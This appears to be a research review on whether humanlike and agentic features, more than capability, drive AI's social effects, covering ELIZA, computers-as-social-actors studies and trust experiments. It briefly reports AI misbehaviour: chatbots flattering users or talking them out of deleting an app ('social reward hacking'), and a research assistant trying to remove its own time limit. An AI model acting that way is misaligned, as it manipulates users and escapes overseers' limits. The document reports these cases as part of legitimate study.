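# Humanlike and Agentic Features as the Main Channel of AI's Social Impact

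## The claim and what would test it

Many AI systems now have humanlike and agentic features as well as skill at particular tasks. Humanlike features, such as a name, a voice or an expression of sadness, lead people to treat a system as a person. Agentic features let a system pursue a goal over several steps and act in the world with little supervision, for instance by filling in a form, sending an email or spending money. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini increasingly have both kinds of features. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, which exist mainly for friendship, romance or role play, depend heavily on humanlike features.

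One view is that AI systems affect society mainly through their humanlike and agentic features, and less through their capabilities. This view combines at least three claims, and evidence for one can be useless for judging another.

The large-effects version, which is the most modest, is that if a developer changes a system's humanlike or agentic features but not its skill, people's feelings, beliefs or behaviour change by an amount that matters. The comparative version is that these changes are also larger than those that come from making the system more capable. The route version doesn't include that comparison. It is that a more capable model affects its users mostly because it seems more like a person or because they let it do more alone. If neither were true, the added capability would affect them little.

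The large-effects version can be true even if the comparative version is false. If a voice doubles the time people spend with a chatbot and a better model triples it, the voice has a large effect, but a smaller one than the better model. Each version should also be judged separately for humanlike and agentic features, since a friendly voice and permission to use a credit card have little in common.

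### Four terms

*All Too Human* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest list of humanlike features, with 19 entries. Thirteen concern what a system says, such as that it has preferences, feelings, needs or a personal history ("I used to live in Shanghai when I was younger"), that it resembles the user, that it is the user's best friend, or that it remembers a band the user likes. The other six are a name, a voice, a face, an avatar, humanlike movement, and an appearance that suggests a gender or another group identity.

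Fluent conversation is hard to classify as a humanlike feature. Akbulut and colleagues count natural language as a humanlike cue, but conversing well is also a skill and a large part of what makes a language model useful. It is also not obvious what a less humanlike alternative would look like. *I Am the One and Only, Your Cyber BFF* (Cheng, DeVrio and colleagues, 2024) points out that people have always produced language, for other people and often about people, so there is no neutral version to compare with. It gives the example of a chatbot that began a sentence with "For an AI like me" and then contrasted its happiness with a human's. The chatbot disclosed that it was a machine but still suggested that it had a self that could examine its own feelings.

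Some of these features, such as a name or a voice, are easy to remove because developers choose them. Others are harder to remove because the model learns them from text that people wrote. Akbulut and colleagues cite an analysis of common sources of training dialogue, which found that a fifth of the dialogues referred to behaviour that would seem humanlike in a machine, such as crying at a film. Post-training, the later stage that shapes a model's manner and values, can accidentally add more of these cues when developers are trying to make the model helpful.

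Anthropomorphism is a person's attribution of human traits to something that is not human, so it is distinct from the humanlike features of the system itself. Someone who feels guilty about leaving a companion chatbot alone because they believe it is lonely is anthropomorphising it. Someone who types "please" to the same chatbot may be doing so too, or may just be polite. The same feature can also be perceived differently depending on the setting. Cheng and colleagues note that people may interpret an expression of uncertainty as human hesitation in one setting and as machinelike objectivity in another. A study that changes a feature therefore has to check whether users' perceptions changed too.

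Discussions of agentic features usually start by defining an agent as something that perceives its environment and acts on it autonomously, in pursuit of goals. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a restaurant booking. The user asks for a table in the evening. The assistant asks about cuisine and location, checks the user's calendar for conflicts, searches the web, offers options, and then fills in and submits the restaurant's booking form. The user delegates the task and the system carries it out. A calculator or translation program, by contrast, works in a predetermined way.

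A well-known legal case is a borderline example of agentic AI. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot wrongly offered a customer a discounted bereavement fare, and a tribunal later held the airline to the offer. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) treats the case as a warning about handing tasks to agents. But making a mistaken offer in a chat, even one the airline had to honor, is much less agentic than planning and carrying out a booking.

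A deeper objection to the term comes from Timaite and Castelle, who dispute in *Agents Without Agency* the assumption that agency is purely a property of an individual system. The objection has less force against the narrower notion of agentic features, which refers to tools and permissions that a developer can switch on or off whatever agency turns out to be. It also helps to distinguish agentic features from humanlike ones. Maeda and Stark observe in *Anthropomorphism as Social Affordance* that mimicry of human traits leads some users to see a language model as agentic. That perception is anthropomorphism, whereas the ability to send an email is an agentic feature, which a system can have without a name or humanlike manners.

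Capability is how well a system performs tasks, apart from how it presents itself and how much it may do alone. The share of contracts a model translates correctly is a clear measure of capability, provided that its tone and permissions stay the same. The ability to plan a long series of steps is harder to classify. It is a skill, but permission to act alone is of little use to a system that lacks it, so capability and agentic features tend to increase together in real products.

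Agency and capability remain distinct in principle, as Gabriel and colleagues' definition of an AI assistant shows. They define an assistant by what its designers intend it to do, not by what it can do, so a system that sends the wrong email on a user's behalf is still an assistant, though a malfunctioning one.

### From ELIZA to AI agents

People have suspected for about sixty years that a program's presentation can move people even when the program has very little skill. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), a history of the program, describes ELIZA as a platform for research into conversation between people and machines, and says it became famous as the first chatbot against Weizenbaum's intention.

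*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a simple program. It scans a sentence for keywords, picks the highest-ranked one, matches the sentence against a template for that keyword, and inserts parts of the sentence into a stock reply. Given "It seems that you hate me", it drops the opening, swaps the pronouns and prints "What makes you think I hate you". If it finds no keyword, it prints an empty remark or reuses something from earlier in the conversation.

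The only serious scripts at the time imitated psychotherapists, because a therapist can ask about something basic without seeming ignorant. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose. Weizenbaum noted that this assumption comes from the patient, as do the knowledge and insight the patient then attributes to the other speaker. One of the program's sample replies, an apology on hearing that the user is depressed, could be listed almost word for word under "internal states" in the list by Akbulut and colleagues.

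According to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, students and colleagues confessed problems in their lives and relationships to ELIZA, a program of about 200 lines of code. They still felt a sense of intimacy after Weizenbaum explained that the program understood nothing. His secretary, who had watched him build it, insisted that he leave the room so she could talk to it in private. These anecdotes favour the large-effects version, since ELIZA had almost no capability that could explain the effect. They have no bearing on the comparative version, because nobody gave the same people a more capable program.

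Experiments followed around 1990. In *Computers Are Social Actors*, Nass (1992) reported that even people with plenty of computer experience judged machines by social rules. For example, they gave more weight to praise from others than to self-praise. In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) reviewed a series of such studies and concluded that people "mindlessly" apply social rules to computers, including gender stereotypes, politeness and reciprocity.

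The best-known of these experiments, published in 1994, tested whether people are polite to computers. A computer tutored students on facts about American culture, tested them and praised its own teaching. The students then rated its performance, either on the same computer or on an identical one in another room. People tend to be kinder about someone's work when that person asks, and the students did the same with the computer. Their average rating was 5.6 when they answered on the computer that had taught them and 4.5 when they answered on the other. The computer that taught them had no face or voice, and it called itself "this computer", never "I".

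Each group had only ten students. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 people and found ratings of 5.7 in both conditions. Heyselaar proposes that people respond socially to technology while it is new and stop once it is familiar. Another possibility is that people today assume all computers share data, and so were polite on both machines. Politeness is also only one of many social responses that the original researchers tested.

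*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) predicts that the finding will hold for chatbots, because they are still new and give richer social cues than a desktop computer. If Heyselaar is right about novelty, though, an effect seen in a one-hour experiment may disappear within a few months, which is a good reason for longer studies.

By 2024 the discussion had turned to systems that are both humanlike and able to act. Gabriel and colleagues, most of them at Google, argue that each property raises new ethical questions. Greater autonomy means more accidents from misread instructions and more power for people with bad aims. Human likeness raises problems of trust, privacy and emotional dependence, and they recommend that assistants not pretend to have a personal history except in very specific situations. In the 2025 article, Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues write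 that names, voices and avatars add to a chatbot's "anthropomorphic pull", and that the ability to act could strengthen it further, for instance when an agent buys its user a birthday present.

### Who holds the comparative version

No author cited here claims that humanlike and agentic features are the main channel of AI's social impact. Cheng and colleagues come closest, arguing that nobody can fully map the social impacts of generative AI without mapping those of anthropomorphic AI. This means that a full account must include anthropomorphic AI, but not that anthropomorphic AI accounts for most of the impact.

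Gabriel and colleagues call the likely effects of assistants profound, but their summary and conclusions do not rank humanlike or agentic features above capability. They also give chapters to employment, misinformation and energy use as well as to anthropomorphism. *Beyond Intelligence*, the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's summary of a workshop Stanford held with Google DeepMind, discusses how autonomous and anthropomorphic assistants should be. Despite its title, it does not compare these features with intelligence.

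Akbulut and colleagues expect harms from humanlike design to become more likely as systems become more capable. If so, humanlike design and capability multiply each other's effects, and asking which is bigger may be the wrong question. The comparative version of the claim is therefore stronger than what they defend, and it needs measurements to support it.

### What a test needs

An experiment has to vary both the model's capability and how humanlike it seems. Suppose researchers take a weak model and a strong one, give each a plain and a humanlike presentation, and randomly assign people to one of the four chatbots. A month later they score some outcome, such as how much people rely on the chatbot's advice. The scores below are invented.

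| | Plain | Humanlike | Gain from humanlikeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 10 | 16 | 6 |
| Strong model | 18 | 30 | 12 |
| Gain from capability | 8 | 14 | |

Humanlikeness adds 6 points to the weak model and 12 to the strong one, an average gain of 9. The gains from capability are 8 and 14, which average 11. Statisticians call the 6-point difference between the two humanlikeness gains an interaction.

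Because humanlike presentation and model strength interact, there is no unique way to divide the credit between them. Moving from the weak, plain chatbot to the strong, humanlike one raises the score by 20 points. If the developer adds the humanlike presentation first, it accounts for 6 of those points, or 30%. If the developer upgrades the model first, the same presentation accounts for 12 points, or 60%. Averaging the two orders gives 9 points, or 45%, but this splits the interaction evenly, and nothing about the chatbots requires that.

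On these numbers, the large-effects version holds if a 6-point gain on the scale matters in practice. The comparative version fails, since humanlikeness adds 9 points on average and capability adds 11, but this result depends on which models the researchers happened to pick. If the better model had been only slightly better, with scores of 13 and 22, humanlikeness would have added 7.5 points on average and capability 4.5, and the comparative version would have held. There is no common unit for measuring a warmer voice against a better model, so for a fair comparison researchers have to specify which changes they are comparing, perhaps the gap between two successive models and the gap between two personas already on sale.

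The route version predicts, more specifically, that capability should have almost no effect in the plain column. Here it adds 8 points there, so humanlikeness amplifies capability's effect but is not the only channel for it. This reading is uncertain, because a strong "plain" model still converses fluently, and some of the 8 points may come from that fluency.

Testing the agentic half of the claim would also require varying whether the model acts without approval. The same model with the same persona could either draft an email and wait for approval or send it without asking. Crossing this choice with the other two gives eight conditions and requires many more participants.

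Researchers have run experiments of this crossed kind. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes one from 2019 by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, who used a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. Participants played against a human or a bot, and the researchers told them, truly or falsely, which it was. The bots were better than humans at drawing out cooperation, but lost that advantage once participants learned they were bots. That result fits the route version, at least in this game. However, the experiment varied the partner's label, not its voice, name or manner of speaking.

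Most other evidence is less direct, and its weight depends on how researchers gathered it. A randomised trial assigns people to conditions by chance, so researchers can attribute a difference in outcome to the condition. A correlational study measures things as they occur. If it finds that heavy users of a chatbot are lonelier than light users, it cannot by itself show whether heavy use caused the loneliness or resulted from it. Case reports, such as the stories about ELIZA's users, describe what happened to one person or a few. They can show that an outcome is possible, but not how common it is.

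## Theories of why presentation and autonomy might matter more

Four arguments support the view that AI affects people mainly through its humanlike and agentic features. They are based on people's tendency to attribute minds to things, the way repeated conversations turn into a relationship, the incentives of the companies that train chatbots, and the loss of responsibility when a machine acts for someone. Each gives a reason to expect large effects, but none includes a comparison with the effects of a more capable model, and most of the objections concern this gap.

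### Attributing a mind

People treat a thing differently once they credit it with thoughts and feelings. *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007), the best-known account of when people credit things with minds, proposes three factors.

The first is that people know far more about being human than about being anything else, so they use that knowledge to interpret unfamiliar things that resemble a person. The second is that people need to predict the things around them to deal with them competently, and imagining intentions is a quick way to make sense of an unpredictable machine. The third is that people need company, which a machine can partly provide if it seems to have a mind.

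Humanlike features work mainly through the first factor, and different features suggest different traits. Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, describe research in which a robot's face alone led people to credit it with feelings and a sense of right and wrong, while arms and legs mattered more for judgements of its physical abilities.

Agentic features may work through the second factor. A system that acts unsupervised is harder to predict, so people may explain its behaviour by intentions even if it has no name or face. *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism* (Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues, 2024) provides a little evidence for this. In its survey, 885 Americans anthropomorphised gadgets more when the gadgets seemed less controllable to them. But this was a correlation, and a gadget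 that seems out of control is not quite the same as an agent working on its owner's behalf.

The third factor is why the theory predicts that the same voice or term of endearment will affect lonely people more. If people see a mind in a machine partly because they want company, lonely people should be especially likely to do so. *Creating social connection through inferential reproduction* (2008) reported three supporting studies, covering gadgets, pets and belief in God. The tendency appeared both in people who were chronically lonely and in people the researchers had made to feel lonely.

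The evidence on chronic loneliness now looks weak. The survey of 885 Americans was a replication of that work, and it found little or no link between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism. The replication's *Reply to PCIRR S2 decision letter #750* acknowledges that many answers were at the very bottom of the scale, so the questions may not have been sensitive enough to detect a link. The replication also did not repeat the experiments that induced loneliness.

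Wanting company may predict how much people anthropomorphise a chatbot better than loneliness does. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had people either chat with Replika or play word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the Replika users, loneliness at the start had almost no correlation with anthropomorphising the chatbot (0.03), while wanting someone to talk to, support or company "right now" had a correlation of 0.40. One possible reason is that people who have been lonely for a long time come to distrust others and stop seeking contact. If so, a loneliness questionnaire may miss many of the people whom a humanlike chatbot affects most.

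The argument also depends on anthropomorphism changing something outside the chat. Replika users who anthropomorphised it more reported a bigger impact on their relationships with family and friends (a correlation of 0.52). However, a weaker version of the same correlation appeared among the people who played word games (0.33). People don't form friendships with word games, so part of the correlation probably reflects how people fill in questionnaires. On a separate scale of social health, anthropomorphism made no detectable difference.

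Even if lonely people respond more strongly, the theory doesn't predict whether they will be better or worse off. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study in which the link between companion use and well-being was most positive among the loneliest people. It also cites other studies that associate intensive use with lower well-being.

### From conversations to a relationship

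The second argument is that some features let a relationship with an AI develop over time. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, list three features of close human relationships: each person's behaviour affects the other, neither person could be swapped for someone else, and past encounters influence later ones. A chatbot that starts afresh in every conversation mostly lacks these features. One that remembers its user provides continuity, and one that adapts to its user becomes harder to replace. An assistant that also carries out tasks creates a practical dependence that conversation alone would not. Kirk and colleagues argue that the user's belief in a relationship is what affects the user, whether or not the AI feels anything.

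They also point out that having detailed information about people is not enough to make them feel close to a machine. Recommendation algorithms track people's tastes, and Britons spend almost five hours a day on their phones, yet few people feel close to either. According to the research tradition that began with Nass's experiments, a machine also has to give social cues and seem to be the source of what it communicates, not just a channel for other people's messages.

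A relationship with an AI system matters because it can change what a person wants. Developers usually treat a user's goals as fixed and the user's feedback as evidence of whether the system has met them. In a long relationship, the system influences both. People are less critical of those they feel close to, and take their advice more readily. Suppose someone starts using a companion app to practise for meeting people, and after six months prefers to spend evenings with the companion. The user gives the app top ratings, and it does satisfy their present wishes, but it has failed to meet their original goal. Kirk and colleagues use the term "socioaffective alignment" for aligning a system with human goals while allowing for this mutual influence.

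They call the corresponding failure "social reward hacking". In ordinary reward hacking, a system scores well in a way its designers did not intend, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to create more mess to clean up. In social reward hacking, a system uses social cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions in ways that gain it a short-term reward, such as a longer conversation or a better rating, but harm the user's long-term well-being. A system can do this by flattering the user or, as Replika chatbots have done, by talking the user out of deleting the app. This can happen even if neither the developer nor the system intends it.

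The obvious reply is that friends, teachers and jobs also change what people want, often for the better. The argument therefore needs some way to tell good changes from bad ones. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *The Code That Binds Us*, propose four values that a relationship with an AI assistant should not violate:

- **Benefit:** the relationship should not consistently cost the user more than it gives.
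- **Flourishing:** it should leave room for the user to grow. A chatbot that always agrees may be pleasant every day and still fail here, since the user never has to reconsider anything.
- **Autonomy:** the user's choices should remain informed and free, which is doubtful if the user can't bear to part with the assistant.
- **Care:** this applies mainly to the developer, who has power over people who depend on the product and should attend to their needs.

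These values rule out the worst cases but don't settle many others. The person in the example might sincerely say that the companion has made life better. Kirk and colleagues accept that it is hard in practice to separate legitimate changes in preference from undue influence. They also note that much of the research on how people respond to computers comes from single sessions, which can't show how someone's wants change over six months.

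### What companies train for

The third argument is that humanlike features might spread whether or not they help anyone, because companies keep the versions of a product that people choose and rate highly. Clicks and ratings record what someone likes in the moment, which is much easier to measure than what they would want after careful thought. Manzini and colleagues expect these incentives to produce assistants that serve short-term wants. People readily like warmth and agreement, so training on approval tends to increase both. Kirk and colleagues describe sycophancy as a by-product of this kind of training.

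Some companies pursue the same result on purpose. Kirk and colleagues quote Replika's chief executive asking how anyone could not fall in love with something that is always there and never criticises.

This argument explains well how common a feature will be, but not how strongly the feature affects each person. A slightly flattering tone might barely change any one user and still matter because so many people encounter it, or it might not matter much even at that scale.

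Another difficulty is that the same pressure also favours capability. People abandon an assistant that keeps getting things wrong, so training on approval should improve a model's answers as well as its manners, and the argument gives no reason to think manners improve more. The pressure towards warmth also depends on what a company measures. If users tire of a warm chatbot after a few weeks, as some month-long trials suggest, a company that tracks whether customers stay for a year has less reason to add warmth than one that asks them to rate single replies.

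### Acting through an agent

The fourth argument is the only one that would apply equally to a system with no personality. Someone who delegates a task to an agent often doesn't see the steps it takes. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* gives the example of a lawyer who asks an assistant to circulate a legal brief for feedback. The assistant fails to infer that only the in-house team should see it, and sends it more widely. The lawyer has breached someone's privacy without deciding to. With an ordinary chatbot, the lawyer would have had to choose the recipients.

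Delegating to an agent raises two separate concerns. The first is accountability, since the user, the developer and the company that deployed the agent can each blame the others. The second is that someone who sets only a goal may feel less responsible for how the agent reaches it, and may ask for results they would hesitate to obtain themselves. Experiments on cheating through machines test this second concern directly.

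Guingrich and Graziano cite a study in which people who saw a more sophisticated mind in an automated vehicle were less likely to blame it for hitting a pedestrian. There is little evidence on this question, but this finding doesn't fit neatly with the natural assumption that a humanlike agent makes things worse because people could treat it as the guilty party.

Employers have also always acted through employees. A manager who demands a sales figure and asks no questions is at least as far from the consequences as the lawyer. AI agents may change the price of delegating and the chance of refusal. An employee can object or report the manager, while an agent will do so only if its developer has set it up to. The 2025 article by Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues suggests, as a starting point, that agents should not do anything that would be illegal for their users to do, and that they should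 check in before high-stakes decisions. If check-ins restore the user's feeling of responsibility, the problem is unsupervised autonomy, and an agent that checks in could still do most of the work without causing that problem.

### Is it really capability?

The most serious objection to all of this is that humanlike and agentic features may owe their effects to capability.

Autonomy is the clearest example of a feature that depends on capability. Manzini and colleagues describe an assistant's agency as drawing on capabilities such as reasoning, memory and planning. People delegate only tasks they expect a system to finish. The risks also depend on what the system can do. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* describes an AI research assistant with a strict time limit that tried to rewrite the code to remove the limit. To do this, it needed both access to the code and the ability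 to edit it.

A developer can still decide whether a given model needs approval before it acts, and that choice may have large effects. The objection therefore doesn't refute the claim that presentation and autonomy have large effects. It is a stronger objection to the claim that they matter more than skill, because skill and permission interact and there is no unique way to divide their combined effect between them.

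The case for warmth is less clear. ELIZA showed that a program with almost no ability can move people, at least for the length of a conversation. But in *Humanizing Machines*, Xiao, Ng and colleagues (2025) conclude from earlier research that people feel uncomfortable with a system, or reject it, when it looks more human than its conversation or reasoning can support. They advise designers to match humanlike cues to the system's competence.

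Competence can itself be a humanlike cue. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026), a review of research, identified four things that lead children to anthropomorphise chatbots. Three correspond to the factors in Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo's theory. The fourth is the chatbot's demonstrated cognitive ability, such as drawing inferences from context or matching people at creative tasks. This supports the route version of the claim, in which a better model affects people because it seems more like a person, but counts against crediting the effect to presentation alone.

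Borges and Gill (2026) argue in *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* that six design choices lead people to stop seeing an AI agent as a tool and start seeing it as a social being, regardless of the model's capability. These are a name, a visual identity, a place in the user's contacts, a personality drawn from the user's own, membership of group chats, and persistence over time. They point out that the same model can feel like a tool in one interface and a social being in another.

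Borges and Gill's evidence comes mostly from Borges's own life. He built an agent called Liv, put it in his WhatsApp and Signal groups for two months, and added twelve interviews with group members to his own record. One friend was hurt that Liv had not reacted to a photo of her baby, which suggests that being in the group chat mattered. But Liv also phoned a restaurant, corrected the hostess when she misheard the name, and booked a table within three minutes. A much weaker model with the same name and phone number could not have done that, and it might not have lasted long in the group. Borges and Gill leave controlled experiments to future work, so their claim that capability is irrelevant is still a guess.

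Borges and Gill also report a result that favours the other side. A 2021 meta-analysis of 108 samples, with 11,053 people, found that anthropomorphism moderately increased people's intention to use a robot or similar system. It did so more by making the system seem intelligent, useful and easy to use than by creating rapport. They respond that nearly all of those systems were confined to service transactions, with no lasting place in anyone's life. That is a fair point about companions, but perhaps less so about customer-service bots.

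Finally, AI can change people's behaviour without a persona or autonomy. Manzini and colleagues cite research in which suggested email replies led people to write more positively, and their correspondents to see them as more cooperative. In another study, a slanted writing assistant influenced its users' opinions on a contested topic. Much of what AI might do to work or science doesn't require a persona or autonomy either. A model that translates contracts well could put translators out of work even if it had no persona and a person approved every page.

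### Who makes a chatbot seem social

Takuya Maeda and his co-authors at Western University in Canada raise a different objection. They accept that seeming human matters but deny that the humanlike feature is the cause. Maeda and Quan-Haase (2024) argue that friendly, humanlike conversation can make fallible information seem trustworthy. Stark (2024), in *Animation and Artificial Intelligence*, compares ChatGPT to an animated character. People project will and personality onto a cartoon but don't see the work of the people who made it.

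Maeda and Stark argue that developers, designers, users, institutions and the surrounding culture jointly "animate" a chatbot until some users take it for a social agent. In their view, responses to the harms of companion apps have fallen short because they overlook this network, and responsibility for governing humanlike features should be spread across it.

Phillips and de Visser offer independent support for the idea that features don't work alone. They note that people often attribute intentions or personalities to computers that nobody designed to seem human, and sometimes see nothing human in robots built to look it. For example, a soothing voice that people may not notice on a bank's phone line may mean a great deal to them in an app advertised as a girlfriend.

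Still, a humanlike feature can cause an effect that also depends on other conditions. A randomised trial that adds a voice to an app for half of its users can measure the voice's effect, since both halves share the same culture, advertising and company. Maeda and Stark's account is a reason to be careful about applying that result elsewhere. The voice might have much less effect in another country, or in the same app after the company stops advertising it as a girlfriend.

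## Short experiments on humanlike presentation

Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) tested whether a humanlike style has the same effect in different countries. Their paper, *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, reports two studies with 3,500 people in total. Participants chatted with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for about four minutes in their own language, on everyday subjects such as food. They knew it was a chatbot, and its instructions kept it from claiming to be human.

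### What makes a chatbot seem human

The first study had 1,100 participants in ten countries and did not change the chatbot's style. Afterwards, 68% rated the chatbot somewhat or completely humanlike, 90% rated it at least somewhat intelligent, and 75% rated it at least somewhat conscious.

People gave very different answers when asked to explain in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not. The most common topics were how well the conversation flowed (32%), whether the chatbot understood their perspective (24%) and how fast it replied (22.5%). Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, morality or a soul. These percentages are rough, because an AI model sorted the answers into categories, and two researchers who sorted a sample by hand often disagreed. But sorting errors can't easily explain the gap between 32% and less than 0.5%.

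A developer can slow down a chatbot's replies without changing the model. But following a conversation and understanding someone's point of view are skills that better models tend to have more of, so these answers give some support to the route version of the claim.

Ratings of the chatbot's humanlikeness also varied by country, averaging 3.98 out of 5 among participants in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 among those in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Some of that gap may come from differences in how people in each country use rating scales.

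### Changing the style

In the second study, 2,400 people in six countries each talked to one of four versions of the chatbot. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues varied how humanlike the chatbot's design was and how sociable it was. The humanlike design had a name such as Alex, a human emoji, informal language, and replies that varied in speed and length. The more sociable versions were warm and empathetic, asked follow-up questions, and adapted to the user's style.

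Humanlike design alone raised ratings of humanlikeness by 0.20 points on the five-point scale, and sociability alone raised them by 0.18. The two together raised ratings by 0.386, almost exactly the sum, so there is no sign that either amplified the other. Ratings of the chatbot's competence, intelligence and consciousness did not detectably change, so the experiment largely separates the effect of presentation from that of perceived ability.

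To measure trust, the researchers had participants play a game for real money. Each person received 100 points and chose how many to send to the chatbot. The researchers tripled that amount, and the chatbot decided how much to give back. People sent almost exactly the same amount to the most and least humanlike versions. The difference was 0.002 standard deviations (Cohen's d), and a further test ruled out an effect as big as 0.2, which is conventionally considered small. The trust people reported in the survey did not rise overall either.

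Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that people trust an AI when it seems competent and seems to share their goals, and the new style changed neither impression. The game is a narrow measure of trust, though. Participants knew that the chatbot wanted to maximise its own points, so the game tested whether they expected a selfish player to share. Someone who didn't expect the chatbot to share points could still follow its medical advice.

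People sent more messages to the most humanlike version than to the least humanlike one (d = 0.25). However, the most humanlike version also wrote longer replies, without being instructed to, and this may have made the conversations longer.

Some differences between countries don't show up in the averages. Brazilians who used humanlike versions were more inclined to use the chatbot again, to see it as a friend and to say they trusted it. Japanese participants scored lower on all three measures when the chatbot had the humanlike design without the sociability. The combined style detectably raised humanlikeness ratings in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan.

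These country results are tentative. Each version had only about 100 users per country, enough to reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 or more. The researchers also made 108 estimates (three versions, six outcomes and six countries), and about five of those would look significant by chance alone. They wrote down their plan in advance but, because of an upload error, never formally registered it. Three of the four authors work for Google, which sells chatbots, and the fourth did the research there. The results show that an average effect can't be assumed to hold in every country, but they are weak evidence about Brazil or Japan in particular.

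### Warmth and competence as sources of trust

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, came closer to testing the comparative version of the claim by varying a chatbot's competence as well as its warmth. They had 58 people, most of them around 20 years old, talk to Google's Gemini 2.0. Hidden instructions set each trait to a minimal, medium or maximal level, and each person tried all nine combinations. The table gives the gain from the lowest level to the highest on a seven-point scale.

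| Rating | Gain from warmth | Gain from competence |
|---|---|---|
| Humanlikeness | 1.31 | None detected |
| Similarity to the user | 1.03 | 0.77 |
| Trust | 0.60 | 2.31 |
| Usefulness | 0.53 | 3.02 |

Competence increased trust almost four times as much as warmth did, and it did so without making the chatbot seem more human. This is evidence against the route version, at least for trust. There was also no sign that warmth and competence multiplied each other's effects.

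However, the comparison depends on the range of competence tested. The least competent version was a capable model instructed to perform badly, which few companies would sell. Raising competence from medium to maximal added only 0.34 points of trust, while raising warmth from minimal to medium added 0.54. A developer whose chatbot is already fairly competent but very cold might therefore gain more trust by making it warmer. Each person also used all nine versions in quick succession and rated each after two exchanges, which probably made the differences more noticeable than in ordinary use.

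A second group of 57 people talked to versions of the chatbot that differed in empathy. Some were better at working out what the user felt, and some seemed to share the feeling. Both kinds of empathy made the chatbot seem more human, but only the first raised trust, by about half a point. Working out what someone feels is arguably a skill, so this result also suggests that people base trust largely on what a chatbot can do.

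Financial advice is a harder test because misplaced trust could cost people money. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) tested how 1,256 people, over 90% of them in the United States, responded to an investment recommendation from a chatbot. The experiment varied the chatbot's name ("David" or a code such as "bot#156"), picture (a man's photo or a computer) and tone (friendly or procedural). The friendly tone raised perceived humanlikeness by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale and the man's photo raised it by 0.20, while the name had no effect on its own. Borges and Gill list a name first among the features that turn a tool into a social being, but they had in mind an agent that stays in someone's life.

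None of the three features had a detectable effect on trust. But people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike trusted it more, with a correlation of 0.39 for trust in its competence and 0.59 for trust in its goodwill. Reani and colleagues conclude that the features affect trust indirectly, by changing how human the chatbot seems. This is possible, but the features explained less than 2% of the variation in perceived humanlikeness. The rest came from differences between people, and someone who likes chatbots may well rate them as both more human and more trustworthy. The correlation is therefore of little use for predicting what would happen if a bank gave its chatbot a friendlier tone.

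Advertising a system's abilities doesn't seem to work much better. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, showed 270 Reddit users a discussion of Covid vaccines with an AI panel beside it. The panel gave some users only a summary and others a summary, topic tags and a fact-check. For half of the users, it also explained its output. People noticed the extra functions, but neither the functions nor the explanation reliably made the AI seem more intelligent, humanlike or trustworthy.

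Here too, the correlations were stronger than the effects of the design. Users who thought the assistant was intelligent rated it higher on ability, honesty and concern for their interests. Once Mao and colleagues accounted for perceived intelligence, users who saw the assistant as more humanlike still rated it higher on concern for their interests, but not on ability or honesty. If that link is causal, a humanlike manner could mislead users most about whether a product serves their interests. The experiment can't establish whether it is causal, because the design did not make the assistant seem more humanlike.

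The results probably differ from those of the Gemini experiment because its participants could judge competence from the answers. The Reddit users saw a list of functions and some prepared text, so they had little chance to find out how good the assistant was.

### How people treat human and artificial partners

A real person is about as humanlike as a partner can be, so comparing how people respond to human and artificial partners gives a rough idea of how much making a machine more humanlike could change their responses. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, reviewed 162 such studies and combined results from 146 of them. They included only studies in which the human and artificial partners performed equally well, so a difference in skill can't explain the results.

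People were less generous to artificial partners, by an average of 0.65 standard deviations. For example, they shared less money in games and made less effort to see things from the partner's perspective. They also behaved less morally towards artificial partners (by 0.38 standard deviations) and thought them less competent (by 0.46), even though the partners' performance was the same. There was no reliable difference in trust, how much people disclosed about themselves or how well they did the task.

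If people already trust a machine about as much as an equally able person, making it more humanlike has little room to increase trust, which fits the result of the trust game. This argument isn't conclusive, because a chatbot could be warmer and more patient than the average person, and an average effect of zero can combine increases and decreases in trust. Humanlike features appear to have more room to make people treat machines considerately, but that matters less for the user's safety than trust does.

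Appearance made a difference to some of these judgements. People found the artificial partner less likeable than the human one by 0.54 standard deviations when the two looked different. When they looked the same, the gap was only 0.06 and could have been chance. The gap in perceived competence was also smaller when they looked the same, at 0.17 compared with 0.61. These comparisons are between different studies, which may have differed in other ways. The studies appeared between 2003 and 2024, and their artificial partners included robots and systems controlled by a hidden person, so the averages may not hold for current chatbots.

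### Descriptions of feeling and independence

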